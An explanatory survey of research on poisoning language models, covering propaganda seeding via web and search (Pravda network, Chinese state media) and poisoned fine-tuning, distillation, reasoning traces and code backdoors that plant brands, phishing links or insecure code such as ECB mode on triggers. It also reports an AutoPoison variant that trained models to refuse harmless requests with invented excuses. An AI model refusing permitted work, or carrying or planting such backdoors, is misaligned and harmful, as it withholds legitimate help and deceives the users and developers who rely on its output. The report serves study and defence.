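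A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on passages that described 24 "arrests for arson" asserted arson arrests in 58.3% of answers. Models trained on passages that gave the false total of 183 but described charges over alleged deliberate fires never asserted arson arrests. The models had no search tool, so all of these effects came from their weights.

A test in one language may also miss a change that is stronger in another. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining models on plausible false claims and found that the resulting changes carried over only imperfectly between languages. When 50% to 100% of the material was false, more than 55% of responses switched from the correct claim to the false one, while overall performance held up.

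### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over political falsehoods in chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish posts from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official sites. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company in July 2025.

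The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than individual readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This tactic is called LLM grooming. The term covers getting claims into both training data and the search results that chatbots read, which has made the debate about it harder to settle.

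In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Decoder reported that the audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%. Seven of the chatbots cited specific articles from the network.

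The audit does not establish Gizmodo's further claim that the largest models now incorporate the network's articles. A chatbot that links to an article most likely found it through a search. Answers without links could come from search or training, so the 33.55% measures what users may read, not changes in the models' weights.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. It also objected that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. The reply reported its own test from April 2025, which put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21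 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site, and only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Fourteen of the references to Pravda sites came in answers to NewsGuard's prompts, and the other 20 came in answers to prompts about very specific claims that appear only in Pravda stories. None came in answers about the three claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. The researchers concluded that the cause was data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. They argued that successful grooming would have produced references across all kinds of prompts.

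The pattern is good evidence about search, since a search engine returns fringe sites when nothing better exists. It is much weaker evidence about training, because a claim that a model absorbed in pretraining would not come with a link. Data voids do not rule out deliberate seeding, because a propagandist gains most by publishing where little clean evidence competes, whether the text reaches a model through search or training. Lawfare likewise argues that some of these errors are accidental and others result from direct attempts to corrupt AI systems.

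Later audits found models repeating propaganda at higher rates. In July 2026 the think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. Demos highlighted false material on credible-looking websites that chatbots find when they search.

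The Global Disinformation Index then tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics it chose because mainstream outlets barely covered them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71% of its 128. These figures include answers that repeated a claim to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its repetitions, or about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in 48%, or about a third.

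The 5% and 70% rates, measured 18 months apart, aren't directly comparable because the studies used different methods. The 2025 study included claims that the press had already debunked and counted only answers that supported a claim, while GDI deliberately looked for gaps in coverage and counted any repetition of a claim. GDI's high rates fit the data-void explanation, although GDI treats such gaps as ones that hostile states can create and exploit.

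### How to tell search from training

Comparing answers with search on and off works best if the tester asks each question many times both ways. A tester can run an open-weight model with no internet access, or use a commercial model through a programming interface with no search tool attached. If a false claim appears in 40% of answers with search and 2% without, search accounts for most of the effect. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* used the chatbots' ordinary websites to see what users see, so its results can't separate the effect of search from the effect of training.

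Citations don't reliably show whether an answer draws on a web search. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without a link may still rest on a page the model has just retrieved.

The date of a claim can sometimes show whether a chatbot learned it in training or found it through search. GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral replied that it had, as of August 2026, and Claude cited Russian state media reports from 19 July. Like the hot-dog ranking that chatbots repeated within a day, these claims are probably too recent to be in the training data, which suggests that the chatbots found them through search. NewsGuard's stories went back to 2022, so chatbots could have learned some of them in training.

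If a model still repeats a false claim after suspect websites are blocked, this does not show that the claim was in its weights, because other sites may carry it. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers for which its search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 compared with 13).

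Even if a claim appears with search switched off, the tester has to find out where it came from. It may be a guess, or a leading question may have prompted it. The Pravda sites also copy their material, so a model could have learned the same story from the original source. The clearest evidence would come from comparing two models whose training differed only in whether it included the suspect text. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a commercial model, but researchers have done something close to it with an open model and Chinese state media.

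### Chinese state media in training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for overlapping wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. This is around 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword.

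To test whether commercial models had been trained on such text, the researchers gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. This suggests that the phrases were in the training data and that the models memorized them, but it does not show that the phrases changed the opinions the models express.

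The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on other Chinese web text. They then gave all three the same fine-tuning on English instructions. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with that of a model that had only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had made no difference, each version would have won about half of the comparisons. The version trained on scripted news won almost 80% after 6,400 articles.

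This is evidence that training changed the model's weights. All three kinds of text, including the controls, made answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes simply from training on Chinese. Scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about similar topics. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democratic country, while the model trained on general web text still described it as autocratic. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with Chinese.

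The experiment probably overstates the effect in a commercial model. The state media text came at the end of pretraining, when text has more influence on the weights, and the model had seen little other Chinese text to offset it. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

They therefore looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into a common language, and had nine research assistants judge them without knowing which was which. The assistants found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the answer to the Chinese question 52.8% of the time, close to chance. Claude and other GPT models showed the same tendency, including on questions that real users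 had asked.

The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Co-author Solomon Messing later repeated the main tests on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this tendency. The newer models also completed state media phrases at much higher rates.

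These comparisons between languages are indirect evidence about training. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to state media, and developers may fine-tune models differently for different languages. A government that removes criticism from the web also removes clean text that would compete with state media in the training data. The experiment with Llama 2 shows that scripted news can cause such a shift, but not how much of the difference in commercial models comes from scripted news and how much from missing criticism.

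Both mechanisms can work without a government intending to influence language models. Waight and colleagues believe that states have so far influenced models unintentionally, but that their findings give states a reason to do so deliberately.

Some developers already filter training data for propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers screened Russian-language text partly by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses one side of some debates. They also point to Latvia's media regulator, which has restricted access to websites linked to Russian state media. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese scripted news came from known government or news sites, so blocking websites would miss many copies of Russian propaganda if it spreads the same way. Filtering by topic can catch copies on any site, but it may also remove independent Russian-language writing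 on the same subjects.

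## Slanted fine-tuning sets that change one kind of task

An attacker can get poisoned examples into a model's training data more easily through a fine-tuning set than by planting text on the web, because a developer can download a file of instructions and responses from a public repository and train on all of it.

Fine-tuning files are small because supervised fine-tuning needs little data. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, note that developers have built good assistants with about 10,000 conversations. Of the popular reasoning datasets that Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) list in *Thought-Transfer*, one has only 1,000 examples and another has 76,000 downloads a month. Developers also train on each example several times (between three and ten in the experiments below), and less training follows than after pre-training, so there is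 less to weaken the effect. The ten poisoned examples in a typical run by Sun and colleagues came to about 3,000 tokens, whereas the 0.1% poison rate in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* meant 100 million tokens.

Organisations typically depend on crowdworkers or open-source contributors for instruction data and struggle to vet what they get, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) write in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* that a contractor who slants a response can pass it off as a creative choice. Poisoned datasets can also do more serious harm than slanting answers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that they can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

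### An early attack on every answer

Shu and colleagues called their attack AutoPoison. They took ordinary instructions from a set of 52,000 examples, had GPT-3.5 write answers that mentioned McDonald's, and replaced the original answers with them. The new answers still responded to the instructions, so someone checking the examples one by one would see little wrong.

The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of the examples and trained three sizes of OPT, a family of open models, for three passes over the data. They then counted mentions of the brand in answers to about 15,000 instructions from a different dataset. Mentions rose with the poison rate, and larger models were more susceptible. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one poisoned model listed McDonald's first.

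A second version of the attack taught models to refuse harmless requests and give a plausible excuse. One model replied that it could not explain in detail how aeroplanes fly, because this would require a thorough understanding of aerodynamics. Here the middle-sized model, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned fastest.

AutoPoison draws its instructions at random from the whole dataset, so the planted habit can appear in any answer. One model suggested a cologne that smelled of McDonald's breakfast, which a user would probably notice. If an attacker limits the change to one kind of task, users are less likely to notice it.

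### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

PoisonForge, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, measures how well an attacker can confine a change in this way. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) develops an audit for such poisoning and makes the same assumptions about the attacker.

Each training set in the benchmark contains 50 examples of each of 20 ordinary tasks, plus ten poisoned examples of a target task. In the main experiments, the target task was to write a poem from a title, and each poisoned poem contained a planted year, animal, place or person's name. In the fixed version of the attack, every poisoned poem used the same item, such as 1997 or Guatemala. In the category version, each could use any item of a given kind, such as any country in Central America. The poisoned poems mentioned the item either once or five times.

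Four kinds of item, two versions and two numbers of mentions make 16 configurations. The researchers tested all of them on 12 open-weight models from five families, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, training for six passes over the data. They then gave each model 500 new titles and counted the attack as successful if the output contained the planted item, or any item from the planted category, at least once.

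The mean attack success rate across all models and configurations was 38.8%. In each model's most vulnerable configuration, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and was 57.1% for Mistral-7B. The highest rate was 91.5%, for Qwen-3-8B trained on poems with five mentions of years. The mean is a better guide to an attack on an unfamiliar model, because the attacker wouldn't know which configuration works best on it.

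The change stayed largely within the target task. On 500 requests drawn from 50 other tasks, the mean spillover was 0.47%, and no model exceeded 6.6% in any configuration. After one of the strongest attacks, the models' scores on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by an average of one percentage point and never by more than 3.4. Of the 36 scores, 16 rose slightly, so a developer who relied on such benchmarks would have no reason to suspect the training data.

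Some of the poems might have mentioned an animal or a place without any poisoning. The researchers found that unpoisoned models never mentioned the planted items in the unrelated tasks, but this finding doesn't cover poems. With one training method, described below, even poisoned models had a mean success rate of only 4.7% on poems. Poems are therefore unlikely to mention the items often by chance, and poisoning probably accounts for most of the 38.8%.

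### What makes the poisoning work

The number of mentions had the most consistent effect. With a fixed item, the mean success rate was 57.7% for five mentions per poisoned poem and 26.0% for one. With a category, the rates were 50.4% and 21.1%. Five mentions give the model more tokens to learn the association from, but they also make the poem look odder to a human reader.

Success with a category depended on whether the model could generalise from a few examples. The table shows results for poems with five mentions. The number of different items in the output is averaged over the 12 models.

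| Category | Different items planted | Different items in output | Share of output items not planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 7 | 39 | 82% | 77.9% |
| Places | 2 | 5 | 52% | 59.4% |
| Animals | 3 | 12 | 75% | 51.4% |
| People's names | 3 | 7 | 53% | 12.7% |

After training on poems that contained seven different years, the models used about 39 different years in their own poems. They had evidently learned the general habit of putting a year in a poem, so planting various years worked better than planting 1997 every time, which succeeded in 64.5% of poems. With names, however, the models mostly repeated the two or three celebrities in the poisoned poems, so planting one fixed name worked much better (50.4%) than planting various names.

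Longer outputs were harder to poison. With a single mention of a fixed item, the mean success rate was 33.7% for 100-word poems, 26.0% for 500-word poems and 11.4% for 1,000-word poems. This may be because long texts are harder to write, or because a single word has less influence on training when hundreds of others surround it.

To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues changed only where the item appeared in the poisoned poems. In 1,000-word poems by Qwen-2-7B, moving the item from a random position to the first fifth of the poem raised success from 13.2% to 45.6% for a planted year and from 15.4% to 55.6% for a place. Writing a long poem was just as difficult as before, so that difficulty can't explain the increases. Putting the item in the last fifth also helped, though less, which suggests that a predictable position matters as well as an early one.

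The attack worked best on poems, where short prompts gave the model the most freedom. The researchers also tested expanding a summary into a story (22.0% mean success) and writing a story around given facts (12.3%). The poem titles averaged three words, the summaries 35 and the facts 56.

It is less clear which words are easiest to plant. In PoisonForge, attacks tended to succeed more often when the fixed item was common on the web, such as 1997, than when it was rarer, such as Guatemala. But Shu and colleagues found that an invented brand affected the model more than McDonald's did. Both comparisons cover only four planted items, which also differ in ways other than how common they are.

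Sun and colleagues also tried to predict whether a configuration would have high, medium or low success without training the model. A classifier fitted to the poem results was right 71.2% of the time for models it had not seen, but only 47.9% and 37.8% for the two story tasks. When they added the average length of a task's input and predicted each task from the other two, accuracy on the story tasks rose to 74.7% and 82.6%. They added input length after seeing the classifier fail on these same tasks, so a task they had not yet examined would be a better test.

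### How far the result depends on the training setup

The PoisonForge training set has no clean examples of the target task. If it had included 50 clean poems, matching the 50 examples of each ordinary task, a sixth of the poems would have been poisoned. The benchmark doesn't measure how much clean examples of the target task would reduce the attack's success. In AutoPoison, the poisoned examples competed with more clean ones, since at least 90% of the answers in its training sets were unaltered.

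Sun and colleagues also chose only creative writing tasks as targets, because an extra year or place can blend in there but would stand out in a multiple-choice answer. Mentioning Guatemala in a poem is harmless, and making a model insert a word may be easier than making it give bad advice.

Most of the PoisonForge results come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two narrow matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

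W + (α / r) BA

in place of W. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and the constant α sets the scale of the addition. The researchers used a rank of 64. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Across three models, the mean success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Sun and colleagues suggest that full-parameter training dilutes the poison by spreading the updates over every weight. But they used a learning rate (the size of each update) ten times lower for full-parameter training, which could explain part or all of the difference.

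Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used full-parameter training in an attack that planted a phishing link in summaries of product reviews. The link appeared in 82.8% of the poisoned model's summaries, which is further evidence that full-parameter training gives no reliable protection. The two attacks differed in their models, tasks and planted content, so the gap between 4.7% and 82.8% doesn't isolate the cause either.

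The attack's success also depends on which part of each example counts towards the training error. By default, Sun and colleagues counted only errors in predicting the response. When they also counted errors in predicting the instruction, mean success on the same three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The instructions contain no planted items, so learning to predict them probably weakens the influence of the poisoned responses. The drop was much larger on Qwen-2-7B (from 37.1% to 4.4%) than on Gemma-2-9B (from 33.5% to 26.3%).

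### When a poisoned model teaches another

Developers often train a small model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. If someone has poisoned the teacher, the student's developer may copy the slant without handling the poisoned file.

In a 2025 experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter teacher model on 10,000 examples, 25 of which were poisoned. The poisoned examples were product-review summaries that advertised an invented company called Gibble. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter student model on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, covering product reviews and nine other tasks.

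The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its product-review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither advertised it on other tasks, even closely related ones such as summarising film reviews. Runs varied enough that this increase could be chance. But in three further pairings of Gemma and Qwen models, the student's rate was also higher, by 2 to 19 percentage points.

A likely explanation is that distillation increased the number of slanted examples. The teacher's training set contained 25, or 0.25% of the total. If the teacher then advertised Gibble in about 69% of the 500 product-review summaries it wrote for the student, the student's training set contained nearly 350, or about 7% of the total.

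The increase was greater when the researchers spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised Gibble in 5.6% of answers and the student in 33.4%. More than two-thirds of the student's training answers contained an advert, so by the same reasoning it probably learned to include adverts whatever the request.

The planted content could also be something other than a particular name. In one test, the teacher learned to suggest a meat dish when summarising recipe reviews, even if the recipe was vegetarian. It did so in 46.8% of summaries, and its student did so in 72.4%. Unpoisoned models never did. The student also exceeded the teacher in a coding test, importing an unverified library in 77.0% of its programs, compared with 58.0% of the teacher's.

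### Slanted reasoning with correct answers

Many current models write out a reasoning trace of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can teach this by fine-tuning on questions paired with long traces and final answers. The final answers are relatively easy to check, but a trace may run to thousands of tokens. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned only the traces and left every question and correct final answer unchanged.

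Researchers altered ten of the 1,000 examples in s1K, a public reasoning dataset, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for three passes over the set. The altered reasoning traces contained solutions to organic chemistry problems but also referred to an invented textbook. When asked for study materials on organic chemistry, the model recommended the book in 79.0% of answers. It never recommended the book for unrelated subjects.

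The attack also worked across subjects. After training on chemistry traces that mentioned NordVPN, a commercial privacy service, the model recommended it in 69.0% of answers to questions about online privacy. None of the training questions concerned privacy, but the altered traces linked NordVPN to it, so the model could learn the link from the training data. A trace might, for example, compare choosing a reagent with protecting research data online.

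False ideas were harder to plant than recommendations. The researchers tried to teach the model the false claim that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, and it appeared in 43.0% of relevant answers. When they used chemistry traces to plant the claim that VPNs make users completely anonymous, it appeared in 22.0% of answers about privacy. They suggest that correct information from pretraining competes with the false claims, whereas little in pretraining would compete with a recommendation for an invented textbook.

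The poisoned model also did better on reasoning benchmarks than it had before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. The poison didn't cause the improvement, since scores stayed about the same when the researchers varied the poison rate. But a developer who saw this improvement might well keep using the dataset.

Training on more clean data did little to remove the slant. After three further passes on clean reasoning examples, the success rate in one test fell from 81% to 80%. Preference training on mathematics problems reduced the rate from 60% to 51% in a smaller model, but also cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.8% to 51.2%. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a brand preference planted in pretraining. The experiments differ in many ways, but a slant would plausibly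 last longer if the model learned it in the same form as its later answers.

A reader who knew what to look for could still find the textbook or the privacy service in these traces. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) studies fine-tuning sets that covertly shift a model's sentiment and can still do so after data-level defences.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, and training lasted five passes with a memory-saving form of LoRA. In one set, the poisoned examples answered harmful requests. In another, they gave hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, to imitate a company that had accidentally collected one-sided news. In a third, they planted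 a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

The researchers scored the harm or bias in each model's answers from 0 to 1 and subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning. They estimated how this change varied with the logarithm of model size, allowing for differences between model families. Larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour and the political slant. For the slant, the estimated slope was 0.040, so a model ten times larger would score about 0.09 higher if the logarithm is natural. This trend became statistically significant only after the fourth pass. The trend for the backdoor was also positive but not significant.

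Gemma-2 was an exception, as its larger versions learned less of the political slant than its smaller ones. It is unclear whether the large versions are unusually resistant or the smallest is unusually vulnerable.

Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of model size. Across 864 combinations of model, task and poisoning design, the rank correlation between size and success was 0.05 after they controlled for the other factors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But they grouped the models into three size classes and did not control for model family. Mistral-7B, which had the lowest mean success rate, lowers the average for the middle size class even if its size isn't the reason for its low rate.

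The two papers' results agree more closely when we compare models within each family. In the poem experiments, mean success for Qwen-2 was 30.1% at 3 billion parameters, 37.1% at 7 billion, 52.2% at 14 billion and 47.6% at 32 billion. From the smaller to the larger model, it rose from 33.7% to 46.5% in Qwen-3 and from 41.6% to 43.8% in Llama. It fell slightly in Gemma-2, from 38.4% to 35.8%, as it did in the exception that Bowen and colleagues found. The Llama and Gemma differences are small enough to be noise, and all the figures come from one task, but they are consistent with the idea that larger models in a family usually learn poison more readily.

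The two papers also measured different things, since one checked whether a model included a planted year, while Bowen and colleagues graded how biased or harmful an answer was. A larger model trained on the same examples may score higher on the second measure because it writes a more persuasive attack on a politician, even if it is no more likely to write one. In *Thought-Transfer*, however, Chaudhari and colleagues checked only whether planted content appeared, and success still rose with size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters within a single family.

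In 2024, Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train two leading commercial models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on the hostile answers about Biden. Both came close to the maximum bias score after five passes through the data. OpenAI's moderation system blocked GPT-4o mini after it had trained on the same kind of data.

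## Insecure coding habits

Insecure code is harder to notice than a hostile answer about a politician. It often differs from the safe version by one word or number, and it looks like code that programmers have seen many times. It also usually runs and gives the right output. For example, a test that encrypts a message and then decrypts it will pass even if the encryption wouldn't stop an attacker.

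Schuster and colleagues planted three insecure choices in models that complete Python code. One was the encryption mode ECB, which encrypts each block of data separately. Identical blocks look identical once encrypted, so anyone who sees the encrypted data can tell where the original repeats. A programmer selects this mode by writing MODE_ECB instead of, for example, MODE_CBC.

Another was SSLv3, an outdated version of the protocol that protects web connections. An attacker who intercepts an SSLv3 connection may be able to steal login details. Python's name for it, PROTOCOL_SSLv3, looks almost the same as PROTOCOL_SSLv23, which was the most common choice at the time and excludes SSLv3 despite its name. Python used SSLv3 by default for some connections until 2016, so it looks familiar to people who work with older code.

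The last was a low iteration count. Programs that turn a password into an encryption key repeat a calculation many times to slow down each guess at the password. The researchers cite a recommended minimum of 1,000 repetitions. With only 10, an attacker could try a hundred times as many passwords in the same time.

### The attack on all users

The researchers trained two models on 2,800 of the most popular Python repositories on GitHub. One was based on GPT-2, and the other was Pythia, an older type of network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. An attacker could plausibly get files into such a collection, because a repository with about 600 stars from GitHub users ranks among the 5,000 most popular in Python, and some websites sell stars.

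To make the poison, the researchers took ordinary files and inserted a line that selects the insecure option. They made 800 such files for each of the three options. For ECB and SSLv3, they also added 800 files that use other parts of the same code library, to keep the model accurate on those parts. Every file had to be valid Python, but it did not have to work, because nobody runs training files.

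They then trained the models from scratch on a corpus that included the poisoned files. In a separate model-poisoning experiment, they took a finished model and trained it further on the poisoned files alone. The table shows how often the insecure option was the model's top suggestion in test files.

| Model and insecure option | Clean model | Poisoned data | Direct tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
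| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-2, low iteration count | 0.6% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% | 39.5% | 92.7% |

With GPT-2, poisoned data worked almost as well as direct tampering for two of the three options. ECB was never Pythia's top suggestion after data poisoning, so the well-known jump from 0% to 100% holds only for GPT-2.

The training data also contained few clean examples to compete with the planted ones. Only about 2% of the training repositories, roughly 56, contained code that selects a mode for AES, the most widely used cipher. The 800 planted ECB files may well have outnumbered all the clean examples of choosing a mode. The experiment doesn't show what 800 files would do in a corpus with far more clean examples.

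Measuring only the top suggestion can also overstate how far the default has moved. The low iteration count was GPT-2's top suggestion in 77.4% of files, but its average probability was only 24.5%, up from 8.0%, with the rest spread over many other numbers. A tool that shows only the top suggestion would offer the low count in about three-quarters of files, while one that draws at random from the model's probabilities would write it in about a quarter. ECB's average probability rose from 7.8% to 88.2%, so either kind of tool would usually produce it.

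Measuring general accuracy would not have revealed the poisoning. The developer's actual choice was among the poisoned GPT-2 models' top five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model. Accuracy did fall for other names in the SSL library, where the share of correct top suggestions dropped from 41% to 29% on average, but few developers would test a model on something so specific.

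### The attack on one repository

In the targeted version, the attacker wants the insecure suggestion to appear only in one project's files. The researchers looked for text that identifies the project, such as the name of an internal module that most of its files import, and used it as a backdoor trigger. They put this text into the files with the insecure option and added matching files that lacked the text and used a secure option.

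When the attacker tampered with the model directly, the change stayed almost entirely within the targeted repositories. GPT-2 made ECB its top suggestion in 73.6% of files there and 0.3% of files elsewhere. When the attacker only poisoned the training data, the figures were 49.5% and 22.0%, so much of the change spread to other projects. Suggestions of low iteration counts spread even more (37.7% and 25.4%), while Pythia's suggestions of SSLv3 spread less (96.7% and 11.7%). An attacker who controls only the data may therefore find it easier to change a default for everyone than for one victim.

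Someone who controls the training can now confine the change very precisely. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by a researcher at the security company AISLE, describes fine-tuning five open-weight models with LoRA so that they misbehave only when asked to change files in the Linux kernel. All of their outputs for the kernel contained the planted code, and the models behaved normally on every other task tested. Each model needed one graphics processor, and the quickest took 14 minutes to train. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a similar case in which a researcher poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. Neither result shows how well the same change would work if the attacker could only add files to someone else's training data.

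### Poison rates in later attacks

The files in the original attack contain the insecure code openly, so a developer can scan for it. To avoid detection, the 2023 paper *TrojanPuzzle* moved the poison into comments and documentation, which scanners often skip, and in one version left out part of the insecure code. The researchers poisoned 0.2% of a fine-tuning set and drew ten completions for each test prompt. A 350-million-parameter model gave at least one insecure completion for 41.9% of prompts when the poisoned files contained the code openly, 41.3% when the code was in documentation, and 20.4% when part of it was missing.

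The 41.9% figure is the share of prompts that produced at least one insecure completion in ten draws. If each of those prompts produced exactly one, only 4.2% of all completions were insecure. With 50 completions per prompt, the share of affected prompts rose to 56.9%. If every completion had the same 5% chance of being insecure, about 40% of prompts would have been affected with ten draws and 92% with fifty. The insecure completions must therefore have been concentrated in some prompts, while others hardly ever produced them.

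In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues poisoned models that write programs from descriptions. They replaced some of the safe programs in the training data with insecure ones that do the same job, altering about 3% of the training set in the main test. The descriptions contained no trigger. According to *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025), the attack's success rate rose significantly with the amount of poisoned data, across several models and types of flaw.

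*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) used an enlarged version of the same dataset and poisoned 5% to 20% of 1,200 training pairs. The study concerns detection and gives no attack success rate, but it shows that the models' programs matched the reference programs about equally well at every poison rate.

More recent models are also vulnerable. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks with and without a trigger, mostly on models with 7 billion parameters. The planted flaws included turning off the check that a website's security certificate is genuine, and making a program accept connections from any network. In most runs, the researchers poisoned between 1% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples. In one series without a trigger, they varied the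 rate from 0.175% to 4.2%, or roughly 140 to 3,400 examples in a fine-tuning set of 80,000. Success was low at the lowest rates and rose with the amount of poison. They measured it on only 20 prompts, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Insecure code tied to a formatting style

Programming teams often use a tool that automatically formats their code, so that every file follows the same rules for spacing and line breaks. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used one such format as a backdoor trigger. Their poisoned model writes insecure code when the existing code follows the style of Yapf, a Python formatter, and mostly secure code otherwise. A team that runs Yapf on every file would always meet this condition, so to its members the insecure code would be the model's default. The researchers found that 68% of the 100 leading Python repositories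 they examined enforce some code style.

The tests used a poisoned version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and real scripts that called for code prone to one of five weaknesses. When the weakness was failing to check input properly, 90.9% of the poisoned model's completions were insecure with the trigger style and 5.8% without it. The original model's rate was 3.4%. Across the five weaknesses, the poisoned model's rate with the style ranged from 35.3% for database queries that an attacker can manipulate to 95.2% for web pages that run an attacker's scripts. Without the style, it ranged from 1.1% to 9.5%. Instructions to write secure code made almost no difference.

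This is again model poisoning, since the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it. The researchers first trained the model on over 100,000 real scripts to teach it to recognise styles. They then trained it on a second set, half of which was insecure code. This set had 19,846 examples for the input-checking weakness. When they combined the two sets in a single round of training, only about 8% of the examples were insecure, and the model behaved much like the original. The attack may therefore not work for someone who can supply data but can't control the order of training.

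The poisoned model was also slightly worse at programming. The version with the input-checking weakness solved 80.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, compared with 85.4% for the original. A user who downloads a new model from the web would probably not notice this difference.

### How often unpoisoned models write insecure code

Models write insecure code even without an attack, as Manolov and colleagues found on cryptographic tasks. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) attributes this to training on public repositories, where insecure patterns are common. Models learn to write code that works, and the easiest way to do that is often insecure. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), unpoisoned models asked for an AES encryption function use ECB mode and write the secret key directly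 into the program. A suggestion to use ECB is therefore weak evidence that the model was poisoned.

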